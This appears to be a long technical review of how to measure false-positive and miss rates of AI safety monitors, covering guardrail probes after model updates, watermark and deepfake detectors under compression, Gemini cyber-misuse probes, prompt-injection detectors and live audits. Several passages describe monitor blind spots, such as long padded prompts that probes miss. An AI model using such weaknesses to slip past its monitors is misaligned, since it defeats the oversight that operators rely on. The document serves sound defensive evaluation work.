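A probe's error rates on the same prompts can change if an operator replaces the model whose activations it reads but keeps the probe and its threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran the same prompts through pairs of publicly available models, one from before an update and one from after. Their probes were trained to detect harmful prompts from the older model's activations, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

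The 18 comparisons covered 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and its detection rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. The fall came when a newer instruction-tuned Mistral replaced an older one. False positives nearly disappeared, but the detection rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

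AUROC barely reflected either change. It fell from 0.917 to 0.911 in the first Mistral update and from 0.978 to 0.973 in the other, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. The update had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, so many scores crossed the threshold but their order stayed much the same. Shire and Kim also tested a published rule based on large drops in AUROC. Across all the model layers they examined in the first group of updates, this rule identified only about 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

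The mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change, as the theory suggests. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, and calculated how many would exceed the threshold. In the second group of updates, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 cases. Adjusting only the mean achieved this in 46. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but cannot predict it.

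These results probably overstate the danger of a routine update. Eight of the ten large increases came from the nine comparisons that started with a base model, but companies usually replace one instruction-tuned model with another. In the other nine comparisons, all but one of which started with an instruction-tuned or otherwise fine-tuned model, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Four successive steps in the later training of two models changed the rate by less than a quarter. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups of comparisons also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

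An overall false-positive rate can hide a change here as well. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the general test set rose by only 17%, but it raised 2.2 times as many false alarms on 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. People who ask such questions would notice the update even if the operator's overall rate looked stable.

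The operator can restore the false-positive rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target value in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported it. Resetting the threshold may not restore the old detection rate. After the update from the base Mistral model, the detection rate on harmful prompts was 35.1% with the reset threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

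### Compressed and re-recorded media

Experiments on images and audio often report AUROC or another figure that leaves out the deployed threshold. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) is an exception that covers speech watermarks, hidden signals that identify speech as machine-made. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% of unmarked calibration recordings. They kept that threshold while passing the test recordings up to eight times through neural codecs, programs that compress speech into tokens and rebuild the sound from them.

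After eight passes through the codec of the dialogue model Moshi, the researchers' own watermark was still detectable in 80.7% of Moshi's speech recordings, compared with 8.3% for an older method called KGW. The same compression can therefore produce very different miss rates for different watermarks. The 1% limit on false positives applies to the calibration recordings, so it does not show how often the detectors flag unmarked speech after compression.

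*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) instead reports the detection rate achievable at a 1% false-positive rate under each kind of compression. This helps compare watermarks because it shows whether a usable signal remains, but not how many false alarms an operator would get by keeping the existing threshold.

Averaging the steps together similarly loses information. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) keeps the original thresholds for image watermarks and measures false positives on distorted, unmarked images, but averages each detector's rate over eight conditions. An average of 2%, for example, could mean 2% in every condition, or 1% in seven of them and 9% in the eighth.

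Confirming a very low false-positive rate also requires a large sample at every step. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests unmarked images after JPEG compression, shrinking and cropping, and unmarked audio after MP3 compression and resampling, with a target false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. Even with no false alarms, the two-sided upper confidence limit is about 3.7/n, as given earlier, so it would fall below the target only with 3,688 or more independent sources, far more than the collection contains. In a graded experiment, the evaluator can at least reuse the same sources at every step.

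Studies of audio deepfake detectors, which try to recognise synthetic speech without a watermark, often report the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed recordings to 0.5 kilobits per second with the DAC codec. The equal error rate was 63% for the detector AASIST, 46% for a lighter version of it and 26% for RawNet2. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to score real speech as more likely to be fake than fake speech.

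Kim and colleagues compressed only the real speech in one comparison and only the fakes in another, because a single equal error rate does not show which class of recordings caused the errors. With DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates, AASIST had high error rates mainly when the real speech was compressed, because the codecs left traces that resembled those of synthetic speech. With X-Codec, the errors occurred mainly when the fakes were compressed, because they had lost some of the traces that identify them as fake. An operator who kept a threshold set on uncompressed audio should therefore expect false alarms with DAC and EnCodec and misses with X-Codec. The study does not measure how many, since it sets a new threshold for each comparison.

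The choice of steps also affects what an experiment shows. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a detector on speech compressed with ordinary formats such as MP3. On one widely used collection, the detector's error was 0.34% on the original recordings and 0.38% at 96 kilobits per second, but 5.65% at 24 and 7.97% at 12. An evaluator who tested nothing below 96 would have concluded that compression was harmless.

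For image watermarks, *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) reports an AUROC close to 1.00 at JPEG qualities of 90, 70 and 50, and 0.83 at quality 30. If the scores of marked and unmarked images follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 16% at a 1% false-positive rate. The rates at an existing threshold could also differ from these. *REALIS* (2026), a collection for testing detectors of AI-generated images, provides an example, though without graded compression. On its hardest group of images, the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of generated images at the default threshold, because it gave low scores to nearly all images, real and generated.

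A small drop in AUROC can also be misleading if the detector performed poorly to begin with. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that heavy video compression lowered the AUROC of leading face-based detectors by 25 to 40 percentage points on one test set. The AUROC of three detectors designed for synthetic video did not fall, but it was already close to chance on the uncompressed videos.

Compression experiments go wrong most easily when the real and synthetic files have different compression histories. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy JPEG compression appeared to improve one detector, but the benchmark's real images were already JPEG files and its synthetic images were not. Re-encoding all images at the same high quality before the test halved the apparent gain in AUROC, from 0.022 to 0.011. With the same correction, a related detector got steadily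 worse under compression, as one would expect.

A detector can learn such a difference during training. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) converted its synthetic test images to WebP, the format of its real ones. At the threshold chosen on validation data, the detector then caught only 24.7% of the synthetic images, because it had relied on traces of the file format. Compressing only the fakes can also produce the opposite error. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), some detectors scored every compressed image as fake, and their AUROC rose. An evaluator should give both classes the same compression history and report the error rate for each.

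Even carefully controlled degradation may fail to reproduce the damage that occurs in practice. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) examines speech played aloud and re-recorded, which makes fakes harder to detect. To test whether noise was responsible, the experimenters added several kinds of artificial noise to the original files. Performance hardly changed, so noise alone does not explain the effect. Room echo is a more likely cause. A table of error rates by noise level would therefore be of little use for predicting errors on re-recorded speech, and an evaluator who expects such speech needs to test the detector on actual re-recordings.

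## Test sets divided by condition

An evaluator can also use different items for each condition, such as one set of short prompts and another of long ones. Separate sets can be closer to what users send than altered versions of the same items, but other differences between the sets, such as difficulty or labelling, can also affect the error rates.

### Probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used nine test sets for monitors that read prompts and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the monitors were probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rest were Gemini models prompted to classify the text. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this kind in its Gemini models.

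Four of the nine test sets contain harmless inputs. One has 33,132 short, ordinary coding prompts, and another has 812 long ones that average more than 900,000 tokens each. The other two contain harmless questions about security, as single prompts or as conversations. The five harmful sets contain short attacks, long attacks, conversations that turn malicious after several turns, attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), and attacks that a language model rewrote as stories. The table gives four of the nine error rates for five of the monitors, along with the weighted error that combines all nine.

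| Monitor | Weighted error | False positives, short coding prompts | False positives, long coding prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Rolling-window probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe | 5.35% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
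| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |

The probes differ mainly in how they combine evidence from many tokens. The mean linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If a harmful request takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it makes up 0.02% of the average and barely changes it. The attention probe weights each token's score based on the tokens in the prompt, but it still missed most of the long attacks.

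MultiMax adds up the highest token scores found by several scoring rules. It missed almost no long attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% on short coding prompts to 7.76% on long ones. A longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which kept both false positives and missed attacks low on long prompts.

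The long attacks contain different requests from the short ones, so the two sets differ in more than length. Length is still the likely reason the attention probe failed, because other monitors caught nearly all of the same long attacks. Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe that they trained the same way as the attention probe but scored with the MultiMax rule. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long coding prompts.

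Prompted language models can also miss long attacks more often than short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. Researchers reported in May 2026 that language models used as monitors miss more dangerous actions in longer transcripts.

### The effect of the weights

The weighted error gives false positives on ordinary coding prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on security questions a weight of 2. The published scores fit this formula:

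weighted error = (50 × average false-positive rate on coding prompts + 5 × average miss rate + 2 × average false-positive rate on security questions)/57

For the mean linear probe, the three averages are about 0.78%, 58.8% and 9.8%, which gives a weighted error of 6.18%. Each harmful set counts for a fifth of the average miss rate, so it has 1/57 of the total weight. Missing every long attack would therefore add only 1.75 percentage points to a monitor's weighted error. The attention probe's 87.88% miss rate on long attacks adds 1.5 points.

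Each set of coding prompts has a weight of 25/57, so raising the false positive rate on one of them by four points worsens the score as much as missing every long attack. MultiMax's false positives on long coding prompts add 3.4 points, and its score is worse than the attention probe's.

A monitor that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of 8.8%, so 6.18% is much worse than it looks. Two of the 16 monitors scored 22% and 38%, well above the 8.8% for flagging nothing.

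Each probe's threshold could not correct the failure on long attacks, because Kramár and colleagues chose it to minimise the same kind of weighted error on validation data that contained only short prompts. They left long prompts out of the main training data because including them made training 22 times as expensive. An attention probe they trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long coding prompts.

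A heavy weight on false positives is reasonable because attacks are rare in real traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, weights of 50 and 5 would treat one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The weights are harder to defend when applied only to the long attacks, since an attacker who knew about the weakness could pad every request.

### Choosing and reporting a weighted score

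There is a good case for a single score. Anyone who sets a probe's threshold has to decide how many extra misses to accept for each false alarm avoided, and a weighted score makes that decision explicit. It also provides a way to choose between monitors when none is best on every test set. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error, but it flagged 14% of the single-prompt security questions, twice the rolling-window probe's rate. An automated search for better monitors also requires a single number, and Kramár and colleagues ran such a search, which tried about 2,500 probe designs.

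For that search, they used the largest of several weighted error rates instead of an average. The weights are 200 for false positives on short coding prompts, 40 for false positives on long ones, and 4 for misses. On the test results above, the maximum is 3.5 for the attention probe, 3.1 for MultiMax and 1.4 for the rolling-window probe, so MultiMax now ranks ahead of the attention probe. With a maximum, good results elsewhere can't compensate for one very bad condition, but improvements outside the worst condition don't change the score.

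Changing the weights can also change which monitor ranks first. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the original weight and thresholds chosen for it, the attention probe ranked third with a weighted error of 0.94%, although it missed 92% of the long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned verdicts without a threshold, so its nine error rates were the same under both sets of weights. It ranked first with the new weights and eighth with the old ones.

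An evaluator should report the weighted score together with its weights, the error rate and number of items for each test set, and the score a monitor would get by flagging nothing. Readers can then reweight the error rates to match their own traffic. They also need to know which conditions were missing from the data used to choose the threshold.

The formula printed in the Gemini study appears to give each test set its own weight, which would make the mean linear probe's error 12.3% instead of 6.18%. The study also gives two different sizes for the set of long attacks, 1,718 and 436, while nearly all the published miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231. Assuming 231 prompts, the Wilson interval for the attention probe's miss rate runs from 83% to 92%, so that probe clearly fails on this set. The interval for the rolling-window probe runs from 1.5% to 6.1%, which is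 too wide to separate it from several competitors.

The weighted score is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times and kept the version with the best validation score. They estimated that, if they repeated this process, the rolling-window probe would beat the best design from their automated search only 51% of the time.

### Subjects and formats

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, to override the ones it should follow. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests seven monitors that read inputs and flag such attacks. Shire and Kim trained three of these themselves: two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, and a simpler classifier based on word frequencies. One of their tests contains 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks for each of four subjects.

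| Subject | DistilBERT, false positives | DistilBERT, detection | Word frequencies, false positives | Word frequencies, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in code and flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, so one monitor can fail in opposite ways on different subjects. The word-frequency classifier also flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, but it detected most of the attacks in code. DistilBERT's pooled rates over the four subjects, 7.4% false positives and 85.7% detection, describe none of the subjects well. An operator would want a higher threshold for legal texts and a lower one for code.

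Each subject's harmless texts come from a single collection. All the legal texts are from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases, so their high false-positive rate may reflect the style of those documents more than their subject. The rate also varies between training runs: DistilBERT's 25.4% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, so an evaluator who trained it only once could easily have found a much higher or lower rate.

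Another test contains only harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about how system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) work. Shire and Kim selected 872 of these by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 for the test. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the general test set, 31% of the look-alikes from public collections and 48% of those written for the test. Its F1 score on the general test set was 0.988. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. It doesn't reflect errors on kinds of harmless prompt that the test set lacks.

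Wrong labels can explain very little of this. One annotator checked 200 look-alikes and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who could not see the first one's labels or the monitors' outputs, agreed on all but one. Security vocabulary seems to be a large part of the cause, since a simple keyword matcher flagged 23% of the look-alikes but none of the harmless prompts in the general test set.

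Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In the model-update experiments described earlier, a new threshold restored the false-positive rate because all the scores had shifted together. Here, in one training run of DeBERTa-v3, 32% of the look-alikes scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the range of real attacks' scores. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for all three of their classifiers. No threshold for any of them kept F1 on the general test set at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the look-alikes from public collections. DeBERTa-v3's lowest false-positive rate under that F1 requirement averaged 22.6%.

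When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alikes to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on the prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested only on prompts they wrote themselves could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The test deliberately concentrates difficult prompts, so these rates do not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. Suppose that 2% of an operator's harmless traffic resembles the public look-alikes and the rest resembles the general test set. DeBERTa-v3's pooled false-positive rate would then be 1.8%, only slightly above the 1.2% on the general test set, but it would block nearly a third of the harmless security questions.

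Unusual formats led to even more false alarms. Shire and Kim put harmless prompts into JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that resembled a system prompt. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 81% of the reformatted prompts, and DeBERTa-PI, a publicly available detector, flagged all of them. However, the prompts came from the look-alike set, where the two monitors flagged 38% and 80% before reformatting. The increase of about 43 points for DeBERTa-v3 is therefore a better estimate of the format's effect than the 81%. This estimate applies to prompts that already sound suspicious, and ordinary questions in JSON might cause far fewer false alarms.

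### Languages

*PIDS-Bench* covers only English. Comparisons of safety classifiers across languages often come from the companies that make the classifiers. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, present a monitor for prompts and replies in six languages, for use on a chip their company is designing. By their own figures, its F1 score is within one point of the strongest open competitor's, and it flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

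Such overall figures do not show how the monitor performs in each language. A low false-positive rate could come partly from the monitor flagging very little in a language it handles badly, so a buyer whose users mainly speak one of the six languages needs both error rates for that language.

*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier may learn to treat a language or script as a sign of danger if that language or script appears in the training data mainly as a way to disguise attacks. Its developers therefore included both harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages. They also claim state-of-the-art results on multilingual benchmarks, based on their own assessment. To check whether the balanced training worked, an evaluator would need harmless prompts on similar topics in every language. If the monitor flagged many more of them in one language, it could still be reacting to the language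 itself, but poor translations or different labelling standards could also explain the gap.

### Non-native writers and edited text

A writer's first language can also affect detectors of AI-written text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and that it fell to 11.6% after an AI system revised the essays. These rates may not apply to current detectors.

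Native and non-native writers may write about different subjects and for different purposes, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tried to hold subject and purpose constant. They collected 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing service, each with a text by a non-native English speaker and a version revised by a professional editor, and ran 13 detectors on both versions. Most of the pairs, 104,752, date from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers treated these as human-written because nearly all predate ChatGPT.

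On the unedited texts from those years, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank. This range reflects the thresholds more than the detectors, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged texts above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. With a calibrated threshold, log-rank had a false-positive rate of about 5% in the text-length experiment described earlier. The 0.0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it detects machine-written text well, because a detector that never flags anything would have the same rate and the study included no machine-written control texts.

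The comparison within pairs is more informative because both versions have the same author and content. Editing lowered the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE, but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 19.9% to 27.3% for LastDE+. MAGE's scores also fell much further on the most heavily edited fifth of the texts than on the least edited fifth. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, since a second table in the study, for the same years, gives a drop of 13.0 points for MAGE instead of 9.1.

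Editing can therefore distort a comparison between groups of writers. If non-native writers use editors more often, part of any difference in false-positive rates will come from the editing, whose effect could go in either direction depending on the detector. Park and colleagues had no texts by native speakers, so they could not measure how much of the gap reported in 2023 comes from editing. They also tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that supplied the documents.

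Recent documents are harder to use because nobody knows for certain which ones people wrote without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) gives results for two commercial detectors on academic papers from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the papers in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology, while GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.1% to 15.2%. These are not false-positive rates, because some of the authors may have used AI.

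Pangram could have produced these results even if its error rates were the same in both fields. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% would flag 2.1% of papers in a field where about 1% were machine-written, and 26.6% in a field where 29% were. If no theologian had used AI, the false-positive rate in theology would be 26.6%. Running the detector on papers published in both fields before ChatGPT's release would help distinguish between these explanations.

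## Observation of monitors in use

A live monitor may process more items in a day than any test set contains, and the items come from the people who use the system. But the logs record only the monitor's score and verdict for each item. The operator usually doesn't know whether the item was harmful or machine-written, so they can't calculate an error rate directly from the logs.

### Block rates and disagreements

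The easiest figure to read from the logs is the block rate, the share of all items that the monitor flags. It mixes correct flags with false alarms:

block rate = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

where b is the base rate. As with the flagged theology papers, the same figure can have several explanations. A block rate of 2% could come from a perfect monitor with a base rate of 2%, or from one with a base rate of 10% that misses 89% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

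False alarms can't outnumber flags, so the false-positive rate is at most the block rate divided by 1 − b, where b is the share of items that are harmful. If an operator is confident that no more than 5% of items are harmful, a block rate of 2% means a false-positive rate of at most about 2.1%. This calculation needs no labelling and works within any condition that the logs record. It gives no limit on misses, because a low block rate in one language could mean that few harmful messages arrive in it or that the monitor can't recognise them.

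Some operators first run a monitor in shadow mode, where it records verdicts on live traffic but blocks nothing. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a monitor that Uber uses with its customer-facing AI agents. Shadow mode shows how many requests the monitor would block, and staff can read those requests before blocking affects any customer. Pal and colleagues claim very low rates of wrong blocks and wrong approvals in production. Checking the claim about wrong approvals requires someone to label requests that the monitor let through, so the reliability of that claim depends on how those requests were sampled.

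Operators also compare the verdicts of two monitors or two policies. Some disagreements come from different rules. For example, Uber's system lets each agent's owner decide whether to block harmless requests unrelated to the agent's job, so two policies may give different verdicts on a request for a recipe and both be correct.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions staff judged whether essays came from people or from AI, and they disagreed with the detector GPTZero in roughly 30% of cases. If the staff and the detector applied the same definition of AI writing, one of them was wrong in each of those cases, so their overall error rates must add up to at least 30%. The disagreements alone can't show how the errors divide between them.

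Agreement is weak evidence too, because monitors tend to miss the same items. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives results for two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on 2,891 machine-written English texts from a benchmark called RAID. Open Pangram caught 72.0% of them, Binoculars 72.7%, and both caught the same 1,670. If the detectors missed texts independently, Binoculars would catch the same share of Open Pangram's finds as of all the texts, and an operator could estimate the total without labels:

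2,082 × 2,102/1,670 ≈ 2,620

About 378 texts got past both detectors, not the roughly 107 that this would imply. The implied number is too low because Binoculars caught 80% of the texts that Open Pangram caught and a far smaller share of the rest.

### Controls dated before ChatGPT

People wrote almost all documents dated before capable language models became widely available, so the operator of a detector for AI-written text can count every flag on those documents as a false positive.

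Isley and colleagues analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it as such with high confidence. The deadline for the 2022 admissions cycle fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the cycles from 2020 to 2022 serve as controls. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from those cycles.

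Isley and colleagues also found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had submitted English test scores. This is good evidence for GPTZero on this kind of essay at this strict setting, and it is very different from the high rates older detectors had on non-native writers' essays in 2023.

The old essays can't show how often GPTZero misses AI writing, since no date guarantees that a text is machine-written. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones). Isley and colleagues think the true share of applicants who submitted AI writing is probably higher, because developers usually tune detectors to avoid false positives, which can leave them with relatively high miss rates. If the false-positive rate stayed near zero, false positives can't explain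 the gap between international and domestic applicants, but a difference in miss rates could explain part of it.

The web study applied the same idea to a much more varied population. It used snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, and treated the 30 snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021 as controls. On these pages, the false-positive rates were mostly well above the 1% for which the researchers had set the English thresholds:

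| Control pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

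Binoculars had more false positives on short pages, as it did in the experiment with shortened texts. Open Pangram, a trained classifier, did worst on long pages. Binoculars has the lower overall false positive rate on English-only pages, but an operator who mainly checks short pages, or pages from universities, would get fewer false positives from Open Pangram.

Bilingual pages made up about 24% of the control pages that the researchers scored as English, but produced about two thirds of Open Pangram's false positives on those pages. Including them raises its false positive rate on the full set from 4.5% to about 10.4%. Common Crawl's language detection assigns the "bilingual" label and can pick up menus and footers, so the author of a bilingual page may have written in only one language.

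The false positives also clustered by site. The researchers suspect that page templates, rather than the writing, triggered the detector. One template can affect thousands of pages, so the large page counts make these rates look more precise than they are. Open Pangram flagged 7.9% of 247,784 English-only pages on the most widely linked sites. But each snapshot had only about 900 such sites, counting all languages, and many probably appeared in more than one snapshot. An evaluator who wants a confidence interval for the 7.9% would need to resample whole sites.

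Some flags might have been correct, since early language models could have written pages before 2022. To check, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on a random 20,100 of the control pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, and Open Pangram had flagged neither. Both detectors come from the same company, but there is no obvious reason the newer one would miss early machine text so consistently, so Open Pangram's flags were very probably false positives.

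The study had to use labelled benchmarks to measure misses, and these may not resemble web pages. Open Pangram detected 36.3% of the machine-written texts in eight languages other than English, yet the study's fitted model implies that it almost never flagged human-written pages without English. An operator who judged the detector by old pages alone would therefore think it worked best in the languages where it misses most machine-written text. Binoculars caught 72.7% of the texts in the RAID benchmark, but the fitted model implies that it flagged machine-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones. That result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody labelled the recent pages.

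The detectors also differ in how often they flag text that people and AI wrote together. The researchers tested them on 353 English essays and scientific texts, each with a record of how many tokens a language model had produced. People had written 95 of the texts alone and 258 with AI. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%, although the two had detected fully machine-written texts about equally well.

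Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three quarters AI-written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts that were less than a quarter AI-written. These are flag rates, not error rates, because whether a flag on a text that is 20% AI-written counts as a false positive depends on the rule the operator wants to enforce, as with the polished Arabic articles.

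Old controls also become less representative over time. People adopt new subjects and formats, and their writing may change as they read more AI text. The web study allows for a change in error rates after 2021, but researchers can't use recent pages to distinguish a rise in false positives from a rise in machine writing without further assumptions. Old texts are of little use as controls for a monitor of harmful content, because a message from 2019 can be as harmful as one from 2026.

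### Random audits

To measure misses in live traffic, somebody has to label items that the monitor did not flag. Suppose that a monitor checks 100,000 outputs and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label all the flagged outputs and find that 600 are harmful. They also label a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find five harmful ones. That is a rate of 0.5%, which implies about 495 misses among the 99,000. The estimated miss rate is

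495/(600 + 495) ≈ 45%

An exact 95% interval for five in 1,000 is 0.16% to 1.16%, or about 161 to 1,151 misses. The miss rate could therefore be between 21% and 66%. The false-positive rate is much more certain, because the reviewers labelled every flagged output. The 400 false alarms are about 0.4% of the harmless outputs at either end of the range.

If the company labelled only the flagged outputs, it would find none of these misses. It would see 600 correct flags and 400 false alarms, a precision of 60%, whether the monitor had missed 50 harmful outputs or 5,000. Raising the threshold could even make the monitor look better, because precision often rises while misses increase.

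The company can also miscalculate the miss rate after drawing a proper sample. If it counts all 2,000 labelled outputs equally, it finds five misses among 605 harmful outputs, a miss rate of 0.8%. But each unflagged output in the sample represents 99 outputs in the traffic, while each flagged one represents only itself, so the calculation has to give each unflagged output 99 times the weight.

A larger sample narrows the interval for the miss rate. With 50 harmful outputs in a sample of 10,000, the interval would be 38% to 52%. Reviewers can label fewer outputs by sampling more heavily from those that score just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated. Suppose that 450 of the 495 misses are among the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and 45 are among the other 90,000. Labelling 500 from each group, instead of 1,000 at random, would cut the standard error of the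 estimated number of misses from about 221 to 126. But the reviewers would probably find nothing harmful among the 500 low-scoring outputs, and the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 540 misses in that group.

If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless outputs as harmful, they will find about five "misses" in the sample even if the monitor has missed nothing. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss and a random subset of the other outputs.

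To get an error rate for each condition, the company has to sample within each condition. Suppose that 90,000 of the outputs are in English and 10,000 in Spanish. A random 1,000 unflagged outputs would include only about 100 in Spanish. The company instead labels 1,000 unflagged outputs in each language, with these invented results:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 90,000 | 10,000 |
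| Flagged | 960 | 40 |
| Harmful among the flagged | 580 | 20 |
| Harmful in 1,000 unflagged | 3 | 23 |
| Estimated misses | 267 | 229 |
| Estimated miss rate | 32% | 92% |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 9% to 57% | 88% to 94% |

The totals are almost the same as before, with 600 correct flags and about 496 misses, so the pooled miss rate is still 45%. But the monitor fails almost completely in Spanish. This is hard to see from precision, which is 60% in English and 50% in Spanish. The false-positive rate is only 0.2% in Spanish, lower than in English, because the monitor flags so little there.

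The English interval is wide because the sample contained only three misses. If the company could collect 2,000 more labels, it should collect them for English. The Spanish result is already clear enough to act on.

### Signs that measured rates no longer apply

Audits take time, and traffic can change between them. Several methods check the monitor's outputs for signs that its measured error rates are out of date, without needing labels for the new items.

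Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose testing whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is more than a set margin below its accuracy on the developer's test data. The developer trains a small model on labelled data to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. The filter then compares the average of these predictions on the test data with their average on the user's unlabelled data.

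The test starts by assuming that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data are strong evidence against that, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is the right default, because a user with too little data doesn't get a reassuring answer. Pouget and colleagues tested the filter in 29,000 experiments, on tasks that included recognising toxic comments. They report that on a land-use classification task, it detected drops of more than 3% with 100% accuracy.

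The filter works only if the predictions of correctness remain reliable on the user's data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the data have changed. If a monitor starts misclassifying a new kind of attack with high confidence, the filter may not detect the drop in accuracy.

Because the filter relies on accuracy, it is also insensitive to misses when harmful items are rare. If 1% of items are harmful and the miss rate rises from 10% to 100%, accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, so a filter with a three-point margin could correctly classify the monitor as suitable. Running the filter separately in each condition would help find a bad one, but harmful items would usually still be too rare for misses to affect accuracy much.

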